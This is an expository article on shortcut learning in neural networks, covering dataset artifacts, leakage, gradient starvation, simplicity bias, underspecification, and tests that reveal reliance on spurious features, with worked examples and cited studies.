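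The workers had developed habits that let them write quickly. They often wrote an entailed sentence by making the first sentence vaguer, a neutral one by adding a purpose, and a contradiction by adding a negation. In one example, the first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence is that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral one adds that she is providing for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money. Workers also wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Length was also a clue to the label, because neutral sentences had a median of nine words, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

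Some of these habits may have come from the researchers' instructions. The SNLI instructions gave the example of two dogs running through a field, with "animals outdoors" in the entailed sentence and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one. Words such as "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of entailed sentences, and purpose clauses became typical of neutral ones.

Stronger models given both sentences also did better where these clues were present. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the one-sentence classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore overstates how well it compares sentences, although 72.7% is far above chance. The pairs without an obvious clue may also be harder for other reasons.

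The problem extends beyond these two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites a comparison in which classifiers given only one sentence from each pair did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found words that gave away the label in sentence pairs written by three language models. A one-sentence classifier trained on one model's pairs also worked much better on the other models' pairs than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar give-aways. One sign of entailment was a sentence starting with "There", perhaps because language models copy features of the examples in their prompts.

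### Traces of compression and cameras

Software can add a shared feature to the examples after people have collected them. JPEG compression, for example, saves space by discarding fine detail, which slightly changes the pixels. In some datasets for detecting AI-generated images, all the real images are JPEGs and the generated ones are in a lossless format, according to *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024). *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used dataset, learn from compression and image size. A detector that relied only on compression would mistake a generated image for a real one once someone saved it as a JPEG.

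General-purpose models also pick up such traces. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. For the most sensitive encoders, which had learned from images paired with text, a simple classifier could distinguish six levels of JPEG compression from these numbers alone with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing.

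The traces can also interfere with recognising what a picture shows. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner in a collection. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the other pictures in the collection came from a different type of camera than the given photograph. When the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, the success rate could fall below 85%, because the encoder sometimes ranked a different scene taken with that type above the same scene taken with the other type.

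To find out where the sensitivity in that experiment came from, Stojnić and colleagues randomly assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 compression settings. They compressed a chosen share of the training images with the setting for their category and the rest with random settings. As that share rose, networks trained on the images did better on test images with the same pattern and worse on the original test images. The link between category and compression was therefore enough to make the networks rely on compression.

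Weak links between compression setting and category caused no noticeable drop, and the link in the real ImageNet is weak. Its Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), is 0.047, compared with about 0.8 when 80% of the images have their category's setting. An ordinarily trained network was still slightly sensitive to compression. Its accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points depending on whether a test image shared its compression with examples of the right category or of the wrong ones.

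### When the input contains the answer

Data leakage occurs when the training inputs contain information that won't be available when the model has to make a prediction. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube. Zech and colleagues note that these tubes frequently appear in the NIH scans labelled with this condition, so a network could learn to detect tubes. But the tube is there because somebody has already made the diagnosis. Such a network might perform well on scans from another hospital where doctors use the same tubes, and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department.

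Leakage is also common in computer network data. Some classifiers are trained to identify which app or malware family produced a stream of encrypted traffic. They cannot read the content, so they rely on packet sizes, timing and headers, which contain delivery information. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 19 public datasets and found that network addresses and port numbers were among the fields most closely associated with the labels. The people who build such datasets often use these fields to assign the labels.

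Replacing the addresses and ports with random ones reduced the accuracy of a model called NetMamba from 88.5% to 78.2% on one dataset. Setting them to zero reduced it only to 83.1%, so part of the larger drop probably comes from the noise that random values add. On one malware dataset, random values reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing other suspicious fields had mixed effects and sometimes raised accuracy.

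Sequence numbers reveal the label less directly. Each connection numbers its packets from an arbitrary starting point, so the numbers tend to share their leading digits. These digits identify the connection, and every packet in the connection has the same label. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) explains that if a developer splits the packets at random, packets from one connection can end up in both the training and the test data. A model that only recognises the connection then passes the held-out test. Keeping all of a connection's packets in the same set prevents this, but the two sets may still come from the same computer or network, just as the training and test patients in the X-ray study came from the same hospital.

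### Why these features go unnoticed

Some of the shared features were plainly visible. Mount Sinai's archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and these X-rays also carried distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. Researchers seldom check for such features when the labels look right and the test scores are good. They may also assume that machines of the same model produce interchangeable images, or that equal numbers of healthy and ill people make a dataset balanced, even if most of the ill people were scanned on the same machine.

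Other features are invisible. People can't see the difference between two mild levels of JPEG compression, and Bender and colleagues removed most of the visible faults from their scans, but a network could still identify the device. In text, even the most revealing words are fairly rare, so someone reading a few hundred sentence pairs might miss a pattern that a classifier can detect by combining many weak clues.

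The records needed to find a shared feature are often missing. Most image datasets don't include camera settings, so Ramos and colleagues had to collect 356,459 photographs from Flickr that included them. Zech and colleagues could not find out how many of the NIH patients were outpatients, so they could not fully explain why the hospitals differed.

People can also mistake a shared feature for part of the task. Negation often makes one sentence contradict another, and a chest tube is a genuine medical finding. The name of the server that a program contacts may be useful for recognising apps but not malware, which can change it to avoid detection. People could also easily mistake another header field, the window size, which gives the amount of data a computer is ready to receive, for a characteristic of the app. When Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable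 network and a slow, unreliable one, the distribution of window sizes differed far more than that of packet lengths.

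## Why training picks up the shared feature

The core feature often predicts the label better than a shared feature such as a scanner's signature or a watery background. Training can still settle on the shared feature because it adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest.

### Two features and two weights

Take the 1,000 examples with labels +1 and −1 again. The core feature always has the same sign as the label, but it is faint, with a value of 0.3 or −0.3. The shared feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 950 examples. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

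score = w_core × core + w_shared × shared

It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The score times the label is called the margin, which is positive when the answer is right:

- margin of the 950 majority examples = 0.3 × w_core + w_shared
- margin of the 50 exceptions = 0.3 × w_core − w_shared

Logistic regression trains this model with the loss log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is close to zero for confident right answers and large for confident wrong ones. How hard an example pushes on the weights depends on p = 1/(1 + e^margin). This is 0.5 for an undecided model, close to 0 for an example it confidently gets right and close to 1 for one it confidently gets wrong. The gradients, here meaning the rates at which training raises each weight, are

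- core: 0.3 × (0.95 × p_majority + 0.05 × p_exceptions)
- shared: 0.95 × p_majority − 0.05 × p_exceptions

Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every example. The core gradient is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the shared gradient is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. The shared feature is less reliable than the core feature, but its magnitude is more than three times as large, so its weight grows three times as fast.

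When the shared weight reaches 2, the majority examples are mostly settled. If the core weight were still at zero, p would be 0.119 for the majority and 0.881 for the exceptions, and the core gradient would be

0.3 × (0.95 × 0.119 + 0.05 × 0.881) ≈ 0.047

This is less than a third of its starting value. In an actual run, the core weight has reached about 0.9 by then, but it adds only 0.27 to the margin because the feature is so faint. Its gradient is even lower, at about 0.04. The 950 examples that could have taught the model the core feature now add almost nothing to the gradient, because the model already classifies them correctly using the shared feature.

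### How long training has to run

However, the exceptions continue to raise the core weight and lower the shared weight. With each step equal to the gradient, training proceeds as follows.

| Steps | Core weight | Shared weight | Margin of the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.4 |
| 13 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −1.8 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| about 260 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| endless | grows without limit | 1.5 | grows without limit |

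For about the first 260 steps, the model gets every majority example right and every exception wrong. Accuracy on held-out data stays at 95% throughout, so a developer watching it might reasonably stop training, although the loss is still falling slowly.

With endless training, the shared weight would become negligible relative to the core weight. Sagawa and colleagues cite the general result behind this. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights. Here the smallest margin is 0.3 × w_core − |w_shared|, so any weight on the shared feature reduces it.

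Developers often try to prevent overfitting by adding a penalty on large weights, such as λ/2 times the sum of their squares. This penalty can keep the model from relying on the core feature, which is faint and so needs a large weight. In this example, with any λ above about 0.003, the model still gets all 50 exceptions wrong when training converges.

### Gradient starvation

The fall in the core gradient from 0.15 to 0.047 is an example of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where a class's most frequent features slow the learning of its rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that when two features are linked in training and differ in strength,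 the stronger one starves the weaker. The proof assumes two classes, a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model.

They also showed the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the clouds, it used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training and several standard precautions against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

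Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can also be useful, because if the dominant feature holds in the test data too, ignoring weaker features keeps the network from fitting accidental ones. The tendency that produces shortcuts can therefore also protect against ordinary overfitting, and you can't tell from the training data alone which it is doing.

### Memorising the exceptions

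In the two-weight model, the exceptions eventually force the core weight up because the model has no other way to get them right. A larger model can instead use details unique to each exception, such as the exact pattern of specks in one photograph. Suppose every example has a private feature of size r that is zero for all other examples. The model can then correct an exception by putting weight on that exception's private feature, without changing any other answer.

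Endless training still looks for the largest smallest margin, which is the same as looking for the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1/0.3, or 3.33, whose square is 11.1. The alternative is a weight of 1 on the shared feature and 2/r on the private feature of each exception, and these squares add up to

1 + 50 × (2/r)² = 1 + 200/r²

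This is smaller than 11.1 once r exceeds roughly 4.5. A mixture of the two solutions has an even smaller sum of squares, only about half as large near this point. Training indefinitely therefore leads to a mixture, which shifts gradually from the core feature to the shared one as r grows. When the private features are small, the model relies almost entirely on the core feature. Once r exceeds about 4.6, the shared feature outweighs the core one, and the model gets new exceptions wrong even though it has memorised the 50 in the training set. Large values of r are plausible for photographs, where private detail is spread over thousands of pixels.

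Real core features are also noisy, which further favours the shared feature. If blur made the core feature misleading in 200 of the 1,000 examples, a model relying on it would have to memorise those 200, compared with 50 for a model relying on the shared feature. Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend to memorise as few examples as possible, so they rely on the shared feature when exceptions to it are rare and the core feature is noisy.

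They tested this by varying model size on Waterbirds, simulated data and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. Every model was trained with extra weight on the rare groups. The table gives the models' worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Best small model | Models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% |
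| Waterbirds | 73.4% | at most 57.6% |
| Simulated data | 71.5% | about 45% |

Larger models had higher average accuracy but lower accuracy in their worst group. The small models could not memorise the exceptions, and the extra weight increased the penalty for getting them wrong, so these models had to use the core feature. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly in their worst group. When the groups in the simulated data were equally large, increasing model size no longer lowered worst-group accuracy, and a large model had the best worst-group result.

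Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a linear model with many noise inputs. With enough of these inputs, the model's accuracy in the worst group is at most one third, compared with more than three quarters for a model without them. The proof requires that at most one example in 2,001 breaks the pattern, a far stronger pattern than in any of their experiments.

### Simple features

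In the cases so far, training picked up the shared feature because of its size. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, looked instead at how complicated a rule each feature requires. For example, a very simple rule based on colour separates white swans from all bears except polar bears. A rule based on shape could separate them almost perfectly, but it would be more complicated. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows.

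The researchers used synthetic data with simple and complex features. A simple feature had positive examples on one side and negative ones on the other. A complex feature arranged them in five or seven alternating bands, so a rule based on it had to change its answer four or six times. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one feature's values among the test examples and left the other features unchanged. If accuracy fell to chance, the network depended on the shuffled feature, and if accuracy stayed the same, the network ignored that feature.

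When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one, even when there were 249 complex features and a single simple one. They were able to learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing. In a test with pictures, each picture had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

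Because both features were perfect or nearly perfect, these results don't show that networks prefer a worse feature. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple feature uninformative in a tenth of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, and kept the complex features perfect. Small networks of six sizes got 94.0% to 94.9% of the test examples right, but only about 50% when the simple feature was shuffled. Their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the examples where the simple feature was uninformative. This matches the rule in the running example that uses the shared feature and memorises the 50 exceptions.

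A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help, but the data were artificial and the bands were designed to be awkward. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because nobody has a general definition of a "feature". In a real photograph, it is hard to count the straight pieces needed to recognise a bird or a lake.

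### Predictive and available features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that affect what a network learns. A feature's predictivity is how often it gives the right label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They varied availability by making the feature larger or hiding it behind complicated transformations. In the two-weight example, the core feature is more predictive (100% against 95%), but the shared feature is more available (1 against 0.3).

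Some reliance on a shared feature can be sensible, because when the core feature is noisy, combining the two gives better answers on similar data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a model that relies less on the shared feature can have a higher test loss on data like the training set. To allow for sensible reliance, Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically best classifier for its data and counted only reliance beyond that classifier's as bias.

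In one study, networks were trained on 3,200 examples with a core feature that was right 90% of the time. The networks relied more on the shared feature when it was equally predictive but larger. When it was large enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive, for example when it was right 85% of the time and 64 times the size of the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

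Networks without nonlinear units had almost no bias toward the larger feature. A linear model can make up for a feature's small size with a large weight, so size mainly affects how long the feature takes to learn. That is why the two-weight model, which is also linear, could still rely on the larger feature for hundreds of steps. This difference in learning time cannot explain the bias that nonlinear networks kept.

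In Hermann and colleagues' theory of a simplified nonlinear network, each feature has a size a and a number μ that rises with its predictivity. The network is biased towards the larger feature if a × μ is also greater for that feature. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature would have to be only about 1.24 times as large for the network to favour it. The calculation uses several approximations, and the bias first appears in a ninth-order term, so the theory is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its strength.

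*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) splits a network's output into directions that the network learns at different speeds. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in each direction shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and κ is a number specific to the direction. By the time a direction with κ = 1 has lost 10% of its error, one with κ = 10 has lost 65%. Shared features that dominate the data have large values of κ, so the network learns them quickly. A feature learned quickly may also keep its influence after training has converged.

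For linear networks, they proved that these features also have more influence on the final answers if the examples within each group vary. The bias persisted when they penalised large margins, so the search for a large margin can't be its only cause. Because every example in the two-weight model has exactly the same feature sizes, training it endlessly favours the core feature more than training on most real data would.

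### The XOR theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a nonlinear network throughout training. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shared feature, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

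The network has one hidden layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, passes it on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and an output weight determines whether the unit votes for +1 or −1. Training uses fresh examples at every step and goes through three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each unit's weight on the shared feature takes the same sign as its output weight, so that the unit votes with the shared feature.
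- The weights on the shared feature then grow exponentially. The weights on the core feature can grow at a similar rate, but the shared feature gets a much larger initial push, by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on a typical input is simply the third number.
- In the last phase, which takes up most of training, the network is confidently right about the majority, so the shared weights grow more slowly. The same confidence shrinks the gradient for the core feature exponentially, and the network hardly learns it.

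Under the theorem, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as d grows. The shared feature therefore stops the network from learning XOR with a number of examples that would be enough, apart from minor factors, if the feature were absent.

The proof requires a nearly perfect correlation, with λ much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of exceptions must fall towards zero as the inputs get longer. The theorem therefore does not cover a fixed share such as 5%. The condition matters only in the last phase, where it keeps the shared weights growing. In a simulation with d = 100 and 10% exceptions, the shared feature still dominated.

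When exceptions make up a fixed share λ of the examples, the shared weights eventually grow past the point where the gradients from the majority and the exceptions cancel. The margin at that point is log((1 − λ)/λ), or 2.94 for 5% exceptions. The shared weight in the two-weight example would also stop there if the core weight stayed at zero. After passing this point, the shared weights shrink, and the core feature has a chance to grow. In simulations with larger shares of exceptions, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500, and the network could end up classifying both groups correctly.

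This evidence is preliminary because LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof only for an idealised single unit. Under their formula for that unit, with a starting core weight of 0.01, the core feature takes about three times as long to overtake the shared one with 1% exceptions as with 5%. In the simulations, the network kept the shared feature after learning XOR and used separate units for each.

### Does the simpler feature always win?

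Models don't always learn the simpler feature. In Hermann and colleagues' tests, linear models had almost no bias towards the more available feature. The two-weight model ends up relying on the fainter one, and the XOR network can learn the harder rule when exceptions are common enough. Architecture also matters, since the convolutional network that sorted stars from moons could not use location, the easy cue for a plain network.

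The claim is also circular if "simple" means only "whatever the network learns first". Shah and colleagues avoided this by defining simplicity before they trained anything, but their definition is hard to apply to photographs. Hermann and colleagues risked the same circularity with Waterbirds, where they inferred that the background was more available than the bird because networks used it more than its predictivity justified. They then tested the idea by making the birds larger, removing parts of the background or taking away its colour, and each change improved accuracy on birds with the wrong background. These tests make availability more than a label for the outcome, but they don't show how to calculate it in advance for a new dataset.

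A model tends to learn an easy feature first, and to keep relying on it if training stops early, exceptions are rare or the model can memorise them.

### Where in the network it happens

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked which layers are responsible. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers and trained networks in pairs, side by side. One network in each pair trained on clean data and the other on data with a shared feature, such as a faint digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. The two networks shared some blocks, and those blocks learned from only one of the two kinds of data. By changing which blocks the networks shared, they measured how much each part of the network added to the errors on clean test pictures.

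No single block accounted for the whole effect. Early layers mostly contributed by picking up the shared feature, and later layers by losing core features that a network trained on clean data would have kept. The pattern varied considerably with the dataset and the architecture, so a repair that changes only certain layers may work for one network but not another. Methods that retrain only the last layer also depend on how much of the core feature survives, because they can only use what the earlier layers still provide.

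### Shape and texture

Texture is the best-known example of a preferred feature in image networks. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes an experiment with altered pictures, such as a cat with the cracked grey skin of an elephant. People nearly always called it a cat, while four classification algorithms tended to classify it as an elephant. Texture is a good guide to the label in ordinary photographs and covers much of the image, so it may be both predictive and available.

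Pictures like this show which feature a network prefers when two conflict, but not whether it can use the other one. A study published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026 tested the features separately. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) (in German, "AI has serious weaknesses in recognising shapes"), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks. Some pictures were plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture such as fur, or many small copies of an object filling the frame, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

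None of the networks matched the human pattern in every condition, and all did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. The networks differed widely in design and training, so the result is unlikely to come from a single design or training choice. But silhouettes carry only some of the information about an object's shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints.

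Researchers disagree about the remedy. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents the gap as structural and not fixable, but comparing existing networks can't rule out that different training would close it. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues more narrowly that the design of purely feed-forward convolutional networks causes their texture bias and that more data will not remove it. By contrast, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, report networks that match human accuracy in experiments on perceiving three-dimensional shape. They trained these networks on image sequences from several viewpoints, together with information about the observer's movement. The task differs from naming a silhouette, so the result does not refute Kayyam, but it shows that some networks can learn about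 shape when the training data require it.

### What larger models and pretraining change

A larger model can represent more complicated core features, but it can also memorise more exceptions. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, increasing model size lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group when exceptions were rare and raised it when the groups were equal in size. The models were small by current standards, so the results don't establish that every large model will behave the same way.

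Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection, could help by making the core feature easier to extract. A network that already recognises many kinds of birds starts with a stronger signal than 0.3. But pretraining also teaches it to recognise water and forest, so the shared feature may become easier to extract too.

In the experiments so far, pretraining has not been enough to stop models from relying on shared features. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds models used the outputs of a pretrained network and still did badly on the exceptions. Hermann and colleagues found that changing the background also affected networks pretrained on ImageNet, and Tsoy and Konstantinov observed shortcuts in ImageNet-pretrained networks that they had fine-tuned. All three studies used fairly small image networks, and ImageNet has shared features of its own. Pretraining on a much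 larger or more varied collection could give a different result, particularly if the collection contains many birds on the wrong background.

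## Which tests for overfitting reveal it and which do not

A model that has learned to recognise water instead of waterbirds can pass most routine checks, because water still predicts the label in the data used for them. To detect the problem, a developer has to change the shared feature, remove everything except that feature, or look separately at examples where the feature and the label don't match.

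### The ordinary checks

The most common check compares the average loss on the training set with the average loss on the validation set. A large gap means that the model has fitted details of individual training examples. In the running example, suppose that the two-weight model puts no weight on the core feature. Its shared weight then settles at 2.94, where the loss is

0.95 × log(1 + e^(−2.94)) + 0.05 × log(1 + e^(2.94)) ≈ 0.20

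The validation set comes from the same source as the training set and also contains about 5% exceptions, so its loss is about 0.20 too. Accuracy is 95% on both sets, so comparing them does not reveal the overfitting. But the model's accuracy is 50% on data where the shared feature is unrelated to the label, and 0% on the minority groups.

A gap does appear if the model has also memorised the 50 exceptions. Its training loss then falls towards zero, while its validation loss stays near 0.20 or rises as the model becomes more confident. Stopping training earlier or penalising large weights can close this gap, but the model still depends just as much on the shared feature.

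Learning curves plot training and validation scores against the number of training steps or examples. They help a developer decide whether to train for longer or collect more data of the same kind. For a model that uses only the shared feature, both curves level off at 95%. Developers usually attribute the remaining errors to noisy labels or too small a model, and neither explanation would lead them to look at the background.

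In five-fold cross-validation, a developer divides the 1,000 examples into five parts and trains five models, each on 800 examples, then tests each model on the 200 it wasn't trained on. This catches results that depend on a lucky split. Each part contains about ten exceptions, so models that use only the shared feature score 95%, give or take a point or two. These consistent scores are evidence that the models will do well on data with the same pattern, but not on other data.

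Cross-validation can reveal a shared feature if the developer splits the data by source, for example by training on all hospitals except one and testing on that one. Researchers often don't do this. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues reviewed published COVID-19 detectors and found that most had been trained and tested on images from the same sources. The studies that used cross-validation also mixed the sources.

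### Equally accurate models can differ

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The held-out test then gives no reason to prefer a model that uses the core feature.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with 10 infectious days, compared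 with less than 5% with 2 days.

Neural networks have far more unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. They tested all the copies on altered ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

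| Test | Standard network | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation destroys detail that any classifier would need, so the low averages don't prove that the networks use shortcuts. The differences between copies are more informative, because all were tested on the same 50,000 pixelated pictures. With that many pictures, chance errors would account for a spread of only about 0.2 percentage points. The copies must therefore have learned somewhat different rules, and their ImageNet scores hardly helped predict which would do better on the altered pictures.

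D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. The 100 resulting models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then gave the models sentences that mentioned a profession and contained "he" or "she", where other clues settled the answer. For each profession, they measured how much the pronoun's gender changed a model's answer and compared this with the share of workers in that profession who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. A developer who tests one model for reliance on a shared feature therefore can't assume that another model trained with the same code will behave the same way.

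In the running example, the core rule would score 100% on the held-out test, against 95% for the shared feature. If blur made the core feature misleading in 5% of pictures, the two rules would tie, and with more blur the shared feature would score higher. D'Amour and colleagues treat this last case as a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use, separate from underspecification. They cite a skin-cancer network that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information that was not in the picture, so a network that ignored them could have scored worse on held-out data.

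### Testing for a suspected feature

Once a developer suspects a particular feature, several tests can distinguish a model that uses it from one that doesn't. In the running example, the two kinds of model would give these results.

| Test | Uses only the core feature | Uses only the shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 100% right | 95% right |
| Minority groups | 100% right | 0% right |
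| Pairs that differ only in the shared feature | 0% of answers change | 100% of answers change |
| Core feature removed | 50% right | 95% right |
| Test set with the pattern broken in half the examples | 100% right | 50% right |
| Data from a new source | 100% right | depends on the source |

Real models usually use both features, so their results fall somewhere in between.

To measure accuracy by group, the developer needs group labels for the test examples but not for the training examples. The lowest group score is the worst-group accuracy. If it is close to the average, the model handles exceptions of the kind in the test set. The test does not detect reliance on features that have no group labels, so a model could do well on waterbirds in forests and still depend on a photographer's signature.

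Paired inputs are a more direct test. The developer changes only the shared feature, for example by pasting the same bird onto water and then onto forest, and checks whether the answer changes. This doesn't require many natural exceptions, but the developer needs a way to change the feature without changing anything else. A pasted bird may have unnatural edges that the model could be reacting to, so a good test includes control edits of the same size that leave the suspected feature alone. If changing the feature doesn't change the answers, the feature could still matter for other inputs, such as blurred birds. Comparing the model's scores instead of its final answers makes the test more sensitive, because a feature can shift a score substantially without changing the answer.

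Some features are hard to edit because they are spread over the whole picture, so a developer can't cut them out as one might cut out a text label. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19.

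Developers can use reduced inputs, which leave out the core feature, in two ways. Training a new model on them shows whether the data contain a usable clue. Gururangan and colleagues did this when they trained a classifier on only one sentence of each pair, but their result could not show whether a model that sees both sentences uses the same clue. Giving reduced inputs to the model under test addresses that question more directly. If the model still does much better than chance, it can use what remains. If it drops to chance, it may still use the shared feature in combination with the core one, or it may be responding erratically to inputs unlike any it was trained on.

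Test sets built to break a pattern are useful when exceptions are too rare to collect. HANS (McCoy et al., 2019) is one such test set for natural language inference. In ordinary datasets, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually follows from it. In HANS, the second sentence always reuses words from the first but follows from it only half the time. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that relies on shared words would label nearly every pair as entailment, so its overall score would be about 50%.

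To build such a set, someone has to write many examples that isolate the pattern, usually from templates. A model that passes may therefore do well only on the kinds of sentence that the templates produce. Testing a single training run isn't enough either. D'Amour and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that scores on such tests vary between fine-tuning runs, and found that they also depend on the random seed used in pretraining.

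Testing on data from a new source can reveal overfitting even if nobody has identified the shared feature in advance. Zech and colleagues used such a test to find that their pneumonia detector did worse in Indiana. But a model that uses only the shared feature is right whenever that feature matches the label. If it matches in 95% of examples at both the original and new sources, the model scores 95% at both, and the test doesn't reveal the overfitting.

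### COVID-19 detectors at new hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

They built two datasets. The first imitated the published studies by combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center that showed no COVID-19. Any difference between these collections therefore matched the label perfectly. The second had 1,596 X-rays with COVID-19 and 96,270 without. Those without the disease came from a single hospital and an earlier period, a difference that was less obvious because all the images came from the region of Valencia in Spain.

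*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports the results as AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Trained on | New X-rays from the same sources | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, websites and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset. Nine other network designs also did much worse there, including some developed specifically for COVID-19.

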